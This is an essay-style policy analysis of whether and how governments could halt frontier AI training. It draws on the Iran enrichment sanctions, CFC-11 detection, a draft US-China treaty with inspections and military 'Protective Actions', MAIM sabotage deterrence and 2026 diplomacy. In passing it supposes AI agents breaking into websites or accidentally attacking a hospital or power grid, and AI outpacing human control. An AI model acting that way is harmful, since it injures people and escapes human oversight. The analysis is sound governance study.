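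Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad enough to include models that could substantially help develop a directly harmful system, and models that someone could modify to do so. Some people might say such a model already exists. A government that halted training whenever experts disagreed about whether a model met this definition would stop many harmless projects, and voters and businesses might not support the next halt.

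His argument supports preparing for a halt more strongly than halting now. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, steering small buyers towards cloud services and researching ways to monitor what chips are doing. None of these measures requires a company to stop training, and a government could use them later for a slowdown or a narrower rule. They also take time to put in place. A government that wanted most of its AI chips to need a licence to operate by 2030 would have to require that feature in new chips several years earlier, since it could not easily add it to chips already in use.

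## Can a halt bind a state that refuses it?

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran six times to stop enriching uranium, and Iran kept enriching. Governments have rarely tried so hard to halt a technology in a country that refused. A state is harder to stop than a company, because no regulator can revoke its licence and its police can keep inspectors out.

### Iran and uranium enrichment

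Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power station fuel or, if they enrich it further, for bombs. Iran suspended enrichment for most of the time between late 2003 and January 2006, while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. After resuming, it ignored requests to stop from those countries, the United States and the IAEA. It claimed that nobody had the right to prevent it from pursuing a domestic nuclear energy programme, according to Carnegie Endowment's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006).

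Those requests were appeals, but on 31 July 2006 the Security Council used its power under the UN Charter to bind member states and issued what amounts to a halt order. Iran had one month to suspend enrichment or face possible economic and diplomatic sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006). The Carnegie Endowment thought the order undermined Iran's legal case. Iran replied that its programme was peaceful, and kept enriching uranium.

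| Resolution | Date | Vote | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14–1 | Order to suspend enrichment within a month |
| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15–0 | Ban on supplying nuclear and missile technology; frozen assets |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more frozen assets |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14–0, one abstention | Travel bans; inspection of some cargo |
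| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12–2, one abstention | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; wider cargo inspections |

The sixth resolution, in September 2008, repeated the order without adding a penalty.

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared plants and counted the centrifuges, so detection was not the main problem. Their number rose from 164 in April 2006 to about 19,000 in late 2013, although only about half of those were running. The UN sanctions made the programme more expensive but did not threaten the whole economy.

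Much heavier pressure came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In 2013 Iranians elected a president who had promised to get sanctions lifted, and that November his government froze parts of the programme. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran cut its working centrifuges to about 5,000 and accepted a low limit on enrichment for 15 years. But the other governments also dropped their original demand and let Iran continue enriching.

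President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. A government considering a halt on AI could reasonably worry that the next American president would take away its reward for complying.

Sabotage and force had mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Iran replaced them fairly quickly. Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 did far more damage, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In November 2026, after another war, Trump was still telling China's president,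 Xi Jinping, that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Iran's case suggests that severe economic pressure, combined with a concession, can get a determined state to accept limits. But the 2015 agreement came nine years after the first order. If training methods improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 in nine years. A state under sanctions could fall well behind the frontier in that time and still build a model that is dangerous by today's standards.

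The Security Council also could not have issued such an order to a permanent member over its objection, because each permanent member has a veto. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members. The Iranian precedent is therefore most relevant when they agree on a halt and a third country refuses it.

### Banned emissions from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows what outsiders can do when a ban is broken inside a country that has accepted it. By 2010 the treaty had banned production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, for nearly all purposes worldwide. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was probably making it illegally.

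Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace where the gas came from. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was at least 40–60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because few monitoring stations were close enough to other possible sources.

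Montzka's team estimated that annual global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about the level before the rise. Park and colleagues (2021) put eastern China's emissions at 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 level. After the findings became public, Chinese officials inspected foam makers and raided illegal producers. But Park's team dated the fall in production to 2017–2018, so it may have begun before the first paper appeared in May 2018.

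Scientists detected this breach without entering China or asking its permission. An AI training run would be harder to detect this way, because it gives off only heat, and so does every large data centre. Even the rise in CFC-11 emissions went on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it.

China's government had also never refused the ban. The violators were companies using a cheaper chemical, and the government had little reason to protect them once foreign scientists exposed the emissions. No country had to impose sanctions. Similar evidence might persuade a state to act against a company that was secretly breaking an AI halt, but it would probably be much less persuasive if the state was running the project itself.

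### A coalition led by the United States and China

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would begin with the United States and China, which no UN order can bind. They would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. A technical body would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto those changes.

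The treaty would ban developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably measure how close a model is to that point, so the treaty would restrict the steps towards it: large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and research into better training methods. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. The coalition would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

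Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have some time to recruit other states, but they would eventually need nearly all of them.

The main incentive to join is access to AI. Members could keep using existing models and build specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, if inspectors could monitor the chips. The coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions on them. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. But companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, whereas a government that wants the most capable AI has no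 obvious substitute for it.

If one member suspected another of cheating, the dispute would go through these steps:

1. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. The Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.
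3. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.
4. Members could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres.

The last step, an attack, would require credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would have to try sanctions and other measures first. A country that attacked would have to announce its targets and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

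These rules would bind smaller members much more tightly than the two founders. The council could order an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country run its own verification programme and take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval. In a dispute between the two, each would in practice depend on its own intelligence services and willingness to attack.

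The time limits may also be too long for an open breach. Suppose a member expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s and began training at 40% of the chips' maximum speed. The training run would pass the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about seven hours and reach 17 times that limit by the end of the five days allowed for an explanation. But it would take more than four months to match the computation used for Grok-3, a frontier model of early 2025, so the other members would probably have time to react. With a million such chips, it would take only about two weeks.

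Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing chips and the factories that make them, which might extend the time a violator needed to a decade or more. They decided against it because it would also end useful AI services. Their choice makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves less time to enforce it.

Under the draft, a member could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later and kept its weapons despite sanctions. To make leaving harder, the draft suggests that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chips or place important data centres in third countries. A country would have to trust its rival a great deal to accept either, because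 the rival could use the same controls in an unrelated conflict.

Countries that never joined would not have consented to any of this. The draft bases Protective Actions on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers reject striking a threat that is not yet imminent. The United States and China could ask the Security Council to authorise force. Authorisation would give the action a stronger legal basis, but another permanent member could veto it.

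### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might restrain one another without signing an agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call this form of restraint Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

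If a state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate its rivals, those rivals would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. They could therefore threaten to sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, they could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb it. A state that expected this would have little reason to begin, because it would spend billions on a project its rivals would not let it finish.

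Like a cloud cut-off, and unlike a fine, sabotage can still avert the harm after a refusal, which makes the threat easier to believe. Let q be the chance that the project leads to disaster for the rival, L the rival's loss in that case, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and K the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. The rival gains by attacking when

sqL > K.

If L is $50 trillion, q is 10% and s is 50% (all invented figures), an attack is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $2.5 trillion. If the rival thinks q, the chance of disaster, is only 1%, that limit falls to $250 billion. A government that publicly dismisses the dangers of AI will therefore have trouble making a threat to attack credible, unless others believe it fears losing the race.

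Critics object that nobody knows which project would justify an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI companies improve their models continually. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI that can improve itself with little human involvement as especially destabilising, but companies are approaching that point gradually. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Governments might disagree about whether a project had crossed a dangerous threshold or was just ordinary automation.

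Supporters can reply that deterrence has often worked with vague limits, and that uncertainty may make a state stop earlier. But a state that can't tell what will provoke an attack may also conclude that it will be attacked whatever it does, which gives it less reason to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree on how to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, but that would require some of the negotiation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

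Hidden facilities reduce s, the chance that sabotage works. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would watch data centres and chips, and could miss a breakthrough that needed few of either. The usual reply is that a frontier project is too large to hide completely and that AI companies are fairly easy to spy on. This reply is more convincing for a training run on 100,000 chips than for research on a few dozen. The threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to bury data centres and spread their chips across many sites, which would make any halt they later agreed on harder to verify.

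The effects of sabotage may not last either. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a cyberattack that crashes a run may set them back only a few hours. Bombing a data centre destroys chips that might take years to replace, but the weights and the methods can survive elsewhere. The rival may have to attack repeatedly, as Iran's enemies did.

Escalation is the most serious danger. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either might answer the bombing of a data centre with strikes on the attacker's territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments explain in advance which steps they would take and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures would help, but many data centres also support banks, hospitals and military systems, so a government under attack might not know that its rival meant only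 to stop one training run.

Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would enforce a narrower halt than the draft treaty. It might deter a state from suddenly trying to dominate the others, but all of them could keep developing more capable models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use the same threat of force to hold everyone below a fixed limit, with inspections and a complaints procedure to make mistaken attacks less likely.

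### Would a halt favour authoritarian states?

Amodei rejects a halt partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His argument is strongest on the risk of cheating. In the earlier example, a secret project involving 200 people had an 87% chance of exposure. If fear of prison made each of them a tenth as likely to report it, the chance would fall to 18%. A democracy that stopped might therefore take much longer to learn of a police state's violation than the reverse.

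The draft treaty would track chips and offer whistleblowers asylum to reduce this disadvantage. The proposal concedes that the treaty would still give up the American lead in AI. It also concedes that the treaty's surveillance of researchers and data centres could help authoritarian governments, but argues that superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible is easier to defend as a claim about today. Even the treaty proposal says that the political will for it does not exist, and nobody has built all the verification it would need. But both could change after a serious accident, so infeasibility is a better argument against relying on a halt now than against preparing for one.

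In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is more dangerous than cooperating, even for the country that expects to win. Besides the risks of rushing, they warn that a race makes nuclear war more likely, because a government that fears permanent domination may attack before its rival builds AGI. They think carefully designed deterrence could be part of the alternative to racing.

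Much of the disagreement depends on how decisive a lead would be. If being six months ahead would give a country lasting control over the others, Amodei is right to fear that an authoritarian state might get there first. But China would then have equally strong reasons to fear an American lead and to sabotage it. If a lead matters less, both countries can slow down more safely, because each would lose less if the other cheated.

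Amodei proposes slowing down while export controls hold China back. By his own estimate of the American lead, that slowdown could last at most six to twelve months. A verified agreement with China could last longer.

### Could trade pressure bring China to an agreement?

The Institute for Law and AI argues that trade pressure could support a bargain with China. A government can raise tariffs in stages and lower them once inspectors confirm that the other side has complied. That makes trade a better tool for a long negotiation than sabotage, which nobody can undo. Trade pressure also resembles the pressure that got Iran to accept limits on its nuclear program, although China has a much larger economy and far more ways to retaliate.

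The trade war of 2025 shows how quickly economic pressure can hurt both sides. That April, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125%. China also restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for cars, electronics and weapons. Both governments suspended most of the new tariffs within about five weeks. The United States could not keep up this pressure for two months over trade, so it probably could not do so for years over AI unless Americans came to see AI as a much greater danger.

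Trump and Xi have since extended their tariff truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. They were due to discuss the truce's future and tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A renewal would be a natural opportunity to ask for something on AI. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and both governments may prefer an easier agreement.

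Access to chips is another possible reward, but it may be losing value. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. He added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, China would benefit from American chips but does not want to depend on them. The United States also can't keep its export controls fully in place, as Amodei proposes, while offering to relax them in exchange for a halt.

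### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House and China's State Council both say the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), though the Trump administration uses the term "super intelligence" where China uses "AI". Neither government's statement requires anyone to stop an activity.

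In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would help if both governments later wanted to define a dangerous model in the same way, but it would not give either government access to the other's models.

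The incident channel also needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggests an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

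A working channel between governments could make deterrence less dangerous. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick warning might persuade China that the attack was not deliberate. China could use the same channel to demand that the agents be shut down, but the American government could still refuse.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, AsiaOne reported. This is the closest the talks have come to a binding restriction, but it covers only one use of AI, and a country could comply while training models of any size. Bessent described no way to verify compliance, and inspectors would find that especially hard because the systems involved would be highly classified.

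Reports of what else Trump and Xi agreed are inconsistent. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gives no details. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said at the same meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The guardrails may simply be the promise about military decisions. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and always keep AI under human control. He made no public offer to limit training.

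Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. At a panel covered by VOA, he said China is close enough to the American frontier in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes limits hard to negotiate.

### The British call for a global pact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point with AI. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. He was responding to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

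10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept away from bad actors. The institute would publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit.

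The Manchester Compact, as Burnham has outlined it, contains no duty to stop. The closest it comes is the idea that people should be able to "step in", but Downing Street does not specify who would do so, when, or with what power over a foreign company. Independent checks could make a later halt easier to verify, but the people carrying them out would need access to training and internal use, and the outline does not promise either.

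Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). His support commits Google to little until there is a text requiring the company to give something up. Trump's agreement would matter more, because the G20 works by consensus. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

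Even a signed compact would probably be only a political declaration, since the G20 has no court, inspectors or power to impose sanctions. Britain could still contribute expertise through its AI Security Institute, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press figures. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. A compact signed then would come almost a year after Anthropic planned to begin training its next model.
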